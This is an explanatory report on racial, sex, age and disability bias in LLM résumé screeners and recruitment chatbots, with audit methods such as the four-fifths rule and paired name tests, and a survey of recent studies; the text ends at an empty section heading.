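# Bias in LLM-based hiring tools and how to audit recruitment chatbots before they are used

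## What LLM hiring tools do and what counts as discrimination

A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Employers mainly use LLMs in two kinds of hiring tools. Screening tools score, rank, accept or reject applications. Recruitment chatbots inform, screen, schedule or interview applicants by text or voice. Usually one firm, called the provider, builds and sells the tool, and the employer, called the deployer, sets it up for its own jobs. Both kinds of tools can treat equally qualified people differently by race, sex, age or disability. In a pre-deployment audit, the employer or an outside tester tests the configured system for such bias and documents the test before the employer uses the system with real applicants.

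The tool's output determines what an auditor can measure. Auditors can compare scores and decisions between groups directly, but somebody has to judge free text before auditors can compare it.

### Where an LLM acts on an application

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and the offer. Its review of current hiring software found AI features for every stage except the offer. An applicant for a warehouse shift supervisor job at a logistics firm, for example, may encounter an LLM's output at seven points.

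| Step | What the LLM produces | Form | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job advert | Duties, requirements, wording | Free text | Recruiter, then the public |
| Questions before applying | Answers about pay, shifts, eligibility | Free text | Usually the applicant alone |
| Pass-or-fail questions | A verdict on, say, "Can you work nights?" | Decision | Recruiter sees only who is left |
| Ranking of résumés | A number or match percentage | Score | Recruiter |
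| First interview | Questions, follow-ups, often a rating | Free text and score | Applicant sees the questions, recruiter the rating |
| Summary | A paragraph or scorecard entry | Free text | Recruiter and hiring manager |
| Rejection | A message | Free text | Applicant |

To rank résumés, the software typically sends the model the text of each one, along with the job description and an instruction to rate the candidate against the requirements. It then sorts the applicants by score. Recruiters officially still decide, but when they read only the top of the list, a low score amounts to a rejection. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved. Another saw no need to double-check the applicants her filter had removed.

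The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), came to a similar view in March 2026. Its report *Recruitment rewired* draws on talks with more than 30 employers and concludes that many probably rely on solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. Most of these employers had thought of their tools as decision support, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). They had all volunteered to talk, so they were probably more careful than average.

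Free text can shape the outcome just as much, and fewer people check it. A recruitment director told Surati and colleagues that his team has Google's Gemini transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager about a job, pull out themes, and write the interview questions and scoring rubrics from them. Those texts set the standard for every later score. Later in the process, a recruiter said they have an assistant summarise each interview and put the summary in the hiring manager's file. The full transcript exists, but "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them." If the summary leaves out the applicant's best answer, the person who decides will probably never know. These accounts come from only 22 US recruiters, 19 of whom answered a message sent to 560 people, so they show how such things happen but are weak evidence of how often.

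A chatbot may answer questions without anyone at the firm reading its answers. If it tells someone that the shifts are "physically demanding" and that person gives up on the job, there is no rejection to count.

Some products now join several of these steps. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reserve the term "recruiting agent" for a system that keeps track of a case, looks things up with tools, and chooses its next step based on what it finds. They call it action-capable if it can also change outside records or start consequential messages. Such an agent could rank an applicant, screen her out and write the rejection without a pause. Zhao and Wei also warn against treating the whole chain as one "AI match score", since the separate decisions have different inputs, users and consequences. An audit of the ranking alone would leave the other steps in the table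 untested.

### How many employers use these tools

Estimates of how many employers use AI in human resources (HR) or recruiting range from about a quarter to more than three quarters, and the high ones tend to come from vendors. SHRM, a US membership body for HR staff that also sells AI training, surveyed its panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Hirevue, which sells AI interviews and assessments, surveyed more than 3,100 hiring managers for its *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) and found that 77% of HR teams used AI weekly or daily.

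Part of the gap comes from differences in the survey questions. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), an academic survey of 1,725 people, found that 67% of respondents used AI at work weekly or daily, but 36% used it that often for HR purposes, and 26% never used it for HR. Only 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to Eurostat figures reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

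The main numbers on interviews come from Greenhouse, another seller of hiring software. In its poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 52% reported using AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (May 2026) surveyed 2,950 active job seekers, and 70% said that nobody had clearly told them beforehand that AI would evaluate them. In late 2025, however, none of the 22 recruiters in the study by Surati and colleagues mentioned using an AI-led interview. That group is small and its accounts are earlier, but they are some reason not to treat 52% as the share of all employers that use AI interviews.

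The surveys disagree most about how often software rejects applicants before a person sees them. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports that 65% of employers say AI rejects some applicants before human review, based on a survey of 1,000 US HR employees by MyPerfectResume, a commercial résumé site. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a Resume Genius survey in which only 6% of hiring managers said AI can advance or reject people with limited human review. Both figures could be roughly right. A manager who wrote the filter's rules may well feel that a human is in charge, even though no human looked at the applicants it removed. In the Resume Genius survey, 19% described such an arrangement.

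Most of these surveys count any kind of "AI", including the résumé parsers and scheduling tools that SHRM found to be typical uses. None of them shows what share of employers let an LLM judge applicants.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, much as British and EU law distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Suppose the warehouse firm's tool gives a résumé 81 points under the name Claire Olsen and 74 under the name Latoya Jefferson, with every other word the same. If the same gap keeps appearing between other names that suggest white and Black applicants, the tool is scoring people lower because of their apparent race. American courts usually ask whether the employer meant to discriminate, a question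 that is awkward to apply to a model. An auditor can ask the simpler question of whether the characteristic changed the result.

Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice rejects one group more often without a sufficient job-related reason. Suppose the firm's chatbot asks every applicant whether they have spent more than six months out of work in the past five years, and rejects those who say yes. More women than men take time out to care for children, so the rule will reject more women. Yet the firm can learn little from such a gap about who can run a shift. CPA Practice Advisor reports that 51% of employers in the MyPerfectResume survey said they use AI to flag "risky" applicants, such as job hoppers or people with career gaps. A requirement to hold a forklift licence might also reject more women, but the firm could defend it if its supervisors drive forklifts.

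The two kinds of discrimination need different tests. If a tester swaps a man's name for a woman's on a résumé, a rule that penalizes career gaps treats both versions alike, so the test does not detect it. Counting how many real men and women pass the screening would reveal the disparity, but not whether a bad rule or a real difference in qualifications caused it.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

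The count works as follows. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given step. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 men and 42 women pass, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, and the women's impact ratio is

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70.

In the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. The warehouse firm's ratio is below 0.8, and 48 women would have had to pass for it to reach that threshold.

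This simple rule can mislead because it ignores sample size and compares only pass rates. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 18 points or more only about one time in a hundred. If only ten men and ten women had applied, and six men and four women had passed, the ratio would be worse, at 0.67, but chance could easily explain it. And if 98% of men and 90% of women get past a question, the ratio of 0.92 easily satisfies the rule, even though women fail five times as often.

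A hiring process can fail the four-fifths rule even when each of its steps passes. Suppose the pass-or-fail questions and the résumé ranking each have an impact ratio of 0.85 for women. An auditor who looks at each step alone will clear both, but women get through the two together at about 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85) of the men's rate. The rule doesn't apply to a chatbot that only answers questions, because it has no selection rate.

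### The paired test and the human baseline

Disparate treatment calls for a paired test, in which an auditor submits two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name. Social scientists ran paired tests long before LLMs, first by sending pairs of trained testers, matched on everything but race or sex, to apply for the same job in person. Critics objected that no two people really match. Written applications avoided much of this problem.

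For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.7% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were random, the quality of the résumés could not explain the gap.

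Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. A Black-sounding name lowered the chance of hearing back by about 2 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%. This gap is the usual human baseline for judging a model, but it is an average over companies that differed widely. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no significant average gap between men and women, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An employer comparing a tool with its own recruiters therefore cannot assume that its recruiters have a 2-point gap.

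Economists take these figures very seriously as evidence of discrimination, but if they are treated as selection rates, they give an impact ratio of about 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. A model could therefore discriminate by name as much as large American employers do and still pass an audit that checked only that rule.

The method's weaknesses also apply to tests of software. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and readers do not always interpret it as the researcher intended. A callback is also not a job offer. In one respect, however, the test works better on a model than on people. A recruiter would notice the same résumé under two names, so researchers have to assign names at random to similar résumés and compare averages. An LLM retains nothing between separate requests unless its builders have added a memory, so a tester can send it the identical résumé hundreds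 of times, changing only the name. Researchers have done this with many LLMs, and the gaps vary in size and even in direction.

### Where the bias comes from, and why deleting names does not remove it

An LLM learns which words tend to go together from human-written text, in which names, occupations and praise are not evenly distributed. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) tested a simpler kind of language model with names from the Boston and Chicago experiment and found that white-sounding names were closer to pleasant words than Black-sounding names were. A name can shift an applicant's score even if nobody has written a rule about race.

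In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, largely by rewarding some answers over others. This may shrink a gap between groups, leave it in place in situations the developers did not think to include, or overcorrect and favour the group they meant to protect. The initial training text alone is therefore a poor guide to which group a finished model will favour. The deployer can also add bias, for instance by giving the model the résumés of past hires as examples of good candidates.

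Removing names from résumés leaves many other details that act as proxies for group membership. A degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, suggests race. A graduation date of 1988 indicates age, and a season with a women's rugby club indicates sex. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental résumé tool that learned from mostly male applicants to mark down the word "women's". Details that reveal little separately, such as a postcode, a second language and a volunteer post, may together identify an applicant's group. An employer cannot delete all these details, because the job may require the degree or the second language.

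With a chatbot there is even less to delete. The applicant writes or speaks freely, and dialect, phrasing and accent come with every answer.

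## What paired tests show about LLMs that screen applicants

Since 2024, researchers have run paired tests on dozens of LLMs, with conflicting results. A widely reported early study found a strong preference for white-sounding names. Most later studies found small gaps in favour of women, but the direction of the racial gaps varied. Researchers have paid less attention to age, but a 2026 test found a disadvantage for older applicants in all ten of the finished models it covered.

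### The early experiments

The claim that AI prefers white-sounding names 85% of the time comes from Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They tested embedding models, which are LLMs that turn a text into a long list of numbers instead of writing a reply. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a screening tool can score each résumé by how similar its list is to the job description's.

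Wilson and Caliskan tested three language models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave each résumé a first name typical of Black or white men or women, then checked whether any group made up more of the best-matching 10% for each job than chance would explain. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names were significantly favored in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names were favored in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names were favored over Black men's in every test.

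The 85% figure counts the tests in which white names had a statistically significant lead, however small. It also depends on which names the researchers chose. To mirror the US population, they had picked white names about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they switched to white names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models were probably reacting in part to how common a name was. Real applicants' names differ in this way too, so the first result may still describe what would happen to them, but it is weak evidence that the models were responding to race itself.

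For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain the files of people who had applied to teach in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a recorded video interview. They gave each language model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked it to write a summary and give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. For the paired test, they made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing the name, the pronouns and other signs of race or sex.

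Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, the women's versions scored moderately higher than the men's. The Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored moderately higher than the white ones, though Mistral's models showed smaller gaps. The researchers then varied the set-up for one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The pattern held when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

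The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rate the original applications and compared the groups' pass rates at different cut-offs. If the district had accepted only candidates who scored 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have passed more often than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants would have passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3 there was almost no difference. The sample was too small to measure these gaps precisely, but two auditors who chose different cut-offs could have reported opposite findings about the same tool. Removing names and pronouns barely changed the ratios between the groups' pass rates, and the models could still work out most applicants' race and sex from the remaining text.

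An, Huang, Lin and Tai ran a much larger test, described in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

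Gaps this small matter only for applicants who score near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with white men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, and Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely.

Averaging the same results can hide a penalty. A Black name raised women's scores by about 0.16 points and lowered men's by 0.30. If an auditor pools equal numbers of men and women, the race gap shrinks to about 0.07 points, which a smaller test would probably miss.

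*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also found bias in favour of women. Seven of the ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias was greatest in healthcare.

### Fourteen models and a change of direction

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report the largest comparison of models so far. They copied the field experiment of Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as they could, with an LLM in place of the employer. For each of about 6,000 entry-level US job postings, they built four pairs of candidates, making 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair differed only in name. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a callback. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero so that the model would give its most likely answer.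 They built 48,048 pairs in the same way to test for sex bias.

Only the pairs with a split decision contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, called back only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is the difference as a share of all pairs:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

That is close to the gap of about 2 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human recruiters. Every later model had either no clear race gap or a gap in favour of Black names. The results for sex follow a similar pattern.

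| Model | Year given | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.12, favours white names | 1.92, favours men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | No clear gap | 5.80, favours women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.61, favours Black names | 1.85, favours women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 3.01, favours Black names | 0.84, favours women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2024 | 0.70, favours Black names | 0.41, favours women |
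| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | No clear gap | 0.53, favours women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 0.37, favours Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | No clear gap | 0.68, favours women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1.04, favours Black names | 2.12, favours women |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 0.40, favours Black names | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 1.04, favours Black names | 0.63, favours women |
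| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 0.67, favours Black names | 0.18, favours women |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 1.60, favours Black names | 0.67, favours women |

"No clear gap" means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the sex gap for Gemma are weak evidence, because they are no longer statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of models tested. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 looks wrong, since Anthropic released that model in October 2025, but moving it by a year would not change the pattern.

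Most of these gaps would easily pass the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5 called back 91% of candidates, so a gap of 2 points gives an impact ratio of about 0.98. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which called back only about a quarter of candidates. With a gap of 5.8 points, it called back roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79, which is just below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

A model with no race gap on average can still treat individual applicants differently because of their names. GPT-oss-120b called back only the white candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black candidate in 1,421. These counts nearly cancel out, but the two candidates received different decisions in about 12% of pairs, although only their names differed. Some of those differences may come from randomness that remains even at temperature zero. The same model called back 13% of candidates in the race test and 45%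 in the sex test, although the instructions were identical. Gao and colleagues do not explain this gap, and it is a reason to treat that model's results with caution.

They interpret the overall pattern as a reversal across model generations. The claim about newer models is well supported for this task, because none of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and none of the 12 with results for sex favoured men. The claim about older models depends entirely on GPT-3.5, which favoured white men in the 2026 test. But Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher, and An and colleagues found that it favoured women and penalized Black men, so its preference in the 2026 test can't be a fixed trait of the model.

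The gaps in newer models also show little sign of shrinking towards zero. They do shrink across OpenAI's three main models, from 2.12 points in favour of white names to 0.61 in favour of Black names to no clear gap. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

The test was also simpler than real screening. The models had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the newer GPT models. All the jobs were entry-level. The prompt gave the employer, job title, location and posting date, but no job description, so the models had no list of requirements to judge candidates against. Many of the models were small, cheap versions, and the test included none of the strongest models of late 2026.

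### Post-training and the age gap

In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers' attempts to correct bias in post-training explain why newer models favour the groups that human employers have tended to reject. Gao and colleagues have a similar theory. Neither team could test it directly, because that requires comparing the same model before and after post-training.

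Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made that comparison with ten open models from ten developers. They wrote job vacancies for 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, and asked each model to choose between two candidates for each vacancy. One candidate stayed the same. The other appeared in eight versions, with a name that suggested race and sex and a graduation year that implied an age either under 35 or over 45. The researchers tested each version 20 times, ten in each order, because the order of the candidates often affects which one a model chooses.

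Post-training lowered the models' callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, with eight of the ten models shifting against older applicants. In the finished models, the penalty for being older ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points, much larger than most of the race and sex gaps in Gao and colleagues' test, although the comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions. When Bone and colleagues had the models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, post-training again lowered older applicants' scores, but by less than a tenth of a point.

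The results for race only partly fit the theory that post-training overcorrects. Post-training moved callbacks an average of 1.5 points towards Black applicants, but two models account for nearly all of that. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 had penalized Black names by about 7 points before post-training and treated them almost equally afterwards. In the other eight models, the average shift was close to zero. So in these open models, post-training mostly removed a penalty where there was one. It also moved callbacks an average of 1.1 points towards women, or 0.5 points without the model that changed most.

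The developer of Olmo 3 had also published versions of the model from between the stages of post-training. Olmo's age penalty rose from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also did the most to make the model choose candidates whose skills and job titles matched the vacancy. An employer who used an earlier version to reduce the age penalty would therefore get a model that was worse at choosing candidates who matched the vacancy. This result comes from a single model, however.

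The age test has a weakness that name tests do not. If two people have the same job title and skills but one graduated 20 years earlier, a reader might conclude that the older person's career has stalled, and a model may have learned to do the same. Rejecting people for that reason could still harm older applicants unfairly, but it differs from rejecting them for their age itself.

### When many employers use similar models

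An audit normally covers one employer's tool. Bone and colleagues also asked what happens to an applicant when many employers use similar models.

Suppose an applicant applies for ten jobs and has a 20% chance of an interview at each. If the employers decide independently, the chance of at least one interview is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same result every time, the chance is only 20%. The applicant gets two interviews on average in both cases, but in the second case four out of five such applicants get none, and sending more applications doesn't help them.

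The experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters showed that human discrimination varies widely between companies, so a Black applicant could often find fairer treatment at another company. That would be harder if most employers bought tools built on a few similar models. Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical crops that are all vulnerable to the same disease.

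Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If each model's preference had been a fair coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have met this definition. The actual rate was 5.6% before the models' post-training and 17.3% after it.

Most of that rise occurred because, after post-training, the models agreed much more about which candidates were better qualified. Their demographic biases became only slightly more alike. Any group of competent recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. But in the finished models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, sex and age. Candidates in different groups had the same qualifications, so weaker applications cannot explain these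 differences.

The experiment probably overstates how closely real employers would agree, because all ten models got the same prompts and short profiles, while employers write their own instructions and choose their own cut-offs. But many employers may use the same provider's tool, running on the same model, which would make their decisions more alike than those of ten different models. A single employer cannot tell from its own results whether its decisions match those of other employers. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators require standardized audits so that they can compare results across firms.

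### Preferred for the job but offered less pay

The direction of bias can also depend on which decision the model is asked to make. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real résumés from 24 industries under men's and women's names. In a second version, they used gender-neutral names followed by pronouns. They asked the models separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much pay to offer.

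Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than men with the same résumé to get a job offer, and were generally rated as more qualified. Yet five of the seven models, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, recommended lower pay for women on average. The largest gap was in consulting, where one Mistral model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Averaged over all industries, the gap was under 3 cents per dollar for every model.

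That 89-cent result came from a prompt telling the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither this instruction nor asking the model to explain its reasoning consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire applicants overall, so an instruction meant to make hiring fairer can change how many people are hired.

The paper appeared in 2026, but it comes from a 2024 master's thesis and covers models from 2023 and early 2024, so the pay gap may no longer exist in current models. An employer that uses an LLM to suggest salaries would still need to test that step separately, because a test of the hiring decision alone would have suggested the opposite bias.

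### A vendor compares its own model with LLMs

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gaps than the paired tests do. It compares nine general-purpose LLMs with Match Score, a model trained specifically on hiring data. All four authors work at Eightfold.ai, the company that built Match Score.

The researchers used roughly 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, removed names and other personal details, and had each model rate the match. They counted candidates who scored at or above a model's median as selected. Match Score's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, while the LLMs' lowest ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. When the researchers split the groups by both race and sex, every LLM's lowest ratio was below 0.8, while Match Score's was 0.906. Match Score also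 ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best LLMs.

Besides the conflict of interest, the study's design limits what we can conclude from these numbers. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of white, 66% of Black and 59% of Native American candidates, but these were real applicants, so differences in experience or in the jobs they applied for may explain part of the gap. For the accuracy figures, a candidate counted as "successful" if the employer had taken them further, for example to an on-site interview. This measure would favour Match Score if recruiters had seen the score when deciding, which the paper doesn't address. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because Match Score is proprietary.

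Even so, the result is compatible with the small gaps in the paired tests. The models received no names here, but they could still respond to differences in schools, employers, skills and wording, which a paired test holds constant. An LLM could therefore pass a name test and still fail the four-fifths rule with real applicants.

### Why the results disagree

The model version explains some of the disagreement. When Gao and colleagues tested different models with the same design, the race gap ranged from 2.12 points in favor of white names to 3.01 points in favor of Black names. But the version cannot explain all of it. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits that reached different results with the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive race and gender bias in résumé screening, while the other found neither but did find discrimination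 by pregnancy and political affiliation.

GPT-3.5 is useful for comparing studies because many researchers tested it. The versions they tested may differ slightly, but the tasks differ much more.

| Study | What GPT-3.5 saw | What it had to produce | Race | Sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real application with interview transcript | Summary and rating from 1 to 5 | Minority applicants higher | Women higher |
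| An and colleagues | Fictitious résumé | Score from 0 to 100 | Black women higher, Black men lower than white men | Women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Short fictitious profile | "Yes" or "no" | White applicants favoured | Men favoured |

The question asked is therefore a likely cause, though the studies also differ in their names, jobs and candidates. A yes-or-no answer reveals a preference only if the preference changes the decision, while a score can reveal one too small to do so. Asking a model to choose between two people adds a bias related to the order in which they are listed. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time when a man and a woman competed. It chose whoever was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. A tester who always listed the women first could mistake this order effect for a large sex bias.

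Studies also disagree because they use different names. Wilson and Caliskan's own result reversed when they chose rarer white names. Comparing two names also doesn't show whether one group gained or the other lost. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) checked this by including résumés with no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or white candidate's name than with no name, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified résumé higher with a man's or woman's name than with no name. Hiding only some applicants' names could therefore create a new inequality.

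Other signals may matter more than names in newer models. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models had smaller biases related to gender and race but still had significant bias related to educational background, which a test that changes only names cannot detect.

The results also depend on how realistic the test is. Gao and colleagues and Bone and colleagues used profiles with a few lines of structured facts, whereas real tools read whole résumés against detailed requirements and the employer's own instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic details about the company could produce race and sex gaps that did not appear with a simpler prompt. Gaebler and colleagues came closest to real conditions by using complete applications, but they built the screening process themselves, for a district that to their knowledge used no such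 tool. Apart from Eightfold's test of its own product, all these studies used set-ups that researchers had designed. An employer can use the gaps they found to decide what to look for, but it still has to measure its own tool with the prompt, jobs and cut-off it will use.

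## What is known about bias in generated text and conversation

The paired tests described so far compared scores and decisions. A recruitment chatbot mostly produces sentences, and it can disadvantage an applicant without rating her. Suppose the warehouse firm's chatbot answers questions about the shift supervisor job, holds a first interview by voice and writes a summary for the recruiter. It could treat equally qualified applicants differently in at least six ways.

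| Harm | Example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different questions or follow-ups | It asks one applicant for a second example and moves on after another's equally short answer | None found |
| Less information | Only some applicants hear that the firm offers fixed shifts | None found |
| Less encouragement or a colder tone | "You might consider applying" instead of "You should apply" | Other settings only (career advice) |
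| Misheard speech | "I led a team" becomes "I left a team" | Hiring (mock interviews) |
| Poor handling of a request for a disability adjustment | A deaf applicant asks to type her answers, and the chatbot repeats how to join by voice | None found |
| A slanted summary | "Able to direct staff" instead of "directed staff" | Hiring (synthetic résumés) |

Researchers have done more work on how models talk about applicants, which is easy to mistake for evidence on how they talk to them.

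### How models talk about applicants

Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *They are uncultured*, gave eight models the opening of a conversation between two coworkers and had each model write the rest. The opening stated the coworkers' race or caste, such as white or Brahmin, and had them remark on a job applicant's, such as Black or Dalit. Brahmins are a historically powerful caste in India, while Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy and still face discrimination in hiring. The jobs were software developer, doctor, nurse and teacher. For each job, each model wrote 30 conversations about race and 30 about caste, for a total of 1,920.

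The researchers looked for seven kinds of covert harm. A conversation could reduce the applicant to a stereotype, or cast doubt on the morals or competence of the applicant's group. It could present the group as a threat to the colleagues' safety and resources, or to their values. It could also belittle the group, or make the colleagues less willing to hire the applicant because of their group. Three annotators labelled 100 conversations, and GPT-4-Turbo labelled the rest. On those 100, GPT-4-Turbo's labels were right 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the type of harm.

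At least one harm appeared in 69% of the conversations about caste and 48% of those about race. (A University of Washington press release gives 48% for all conversations, but there were equally many about each subject, so the overall share is 58%.) All six open models produced harmful text on both subjects. GPT-3.5 produced none about race but some about caste, and GPT-4-Turbo rarely produced any. GPT-4-Turbo was grading its own conversations, so its good result warrants some caution.

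Standard toxicity filters missed most of this. Perspective API, a widely used filter, mostly gave scores below 0.3, the level at which its makers recommend that a person review the text. The models rarely used slurs or obscenities. One wrote of a Black applicant to a mostly white team that "he might have trouble communicating with them", which is politely worded but could still lead an employer to reject him.

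The prompts had colleagues discuss someone who was not there, so the experiment did not test a chatbot that talks to applicants. In every version, the colleagues mentioned his group before the model wrote anything, so the percentages cannot show how much the mention itself affected the results. The six open models were small ones from 2023 that newer models have since replaced.

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used much the same design to study disability bias in newer models, including Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2,820 conversations, two hiring managers discussed a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. Some candidates had no stated identity. The others were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some prompts also gave their gender, nationality or caste.

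At least one of eight harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those where the prompt stated no identity. The measures are broad, however. GPT-4.1 wrote that with the right tools such candidates "can be just as productive as anyone else", and the researchers count this as harm because it treats technology as a way to overcome the disability. Many disabled people would agree with them, but 99.7% is not the share of conversations in which the managers turned against the candidate. A narrower and more worrying result is that the small model Llama-3.1-8B questioned the competence or independence of disabled candidates in every conversation about them. Four commercial and open toxicity filters flagged nothing.

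On caste, this only partly repeats the 2024 experiment. Disabled Dalit candidates were more often valued as symbols of diversity than disabled Brahmin ones, but every candidate with a stated caste also had a disability, and there was no comparison with race. So it is unclear whether newer models still produce more harm about caste than about race. *Sima AIunty* (2026) found caste bias in models that judged marriage matches, and the differences persisted when the prompt told the models to ignore caste. The prompts also told the models to judge as someone of a particular caste from a traditional family, so the models may have been imitating such a person's preferences.

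Attitudes like these could matter a great deal when an applicant asks for a disability adjustment, such as more time or a written interview. No one seems to have published a test of how a recruitment chatbot responds to such a request. HireVue promises "well-defined alternative assessments" for candidates who need them in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025). When a chatbot is the first point of contact, these assessments help only if it recognizes the request and passes it on.

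### Slanted summaries

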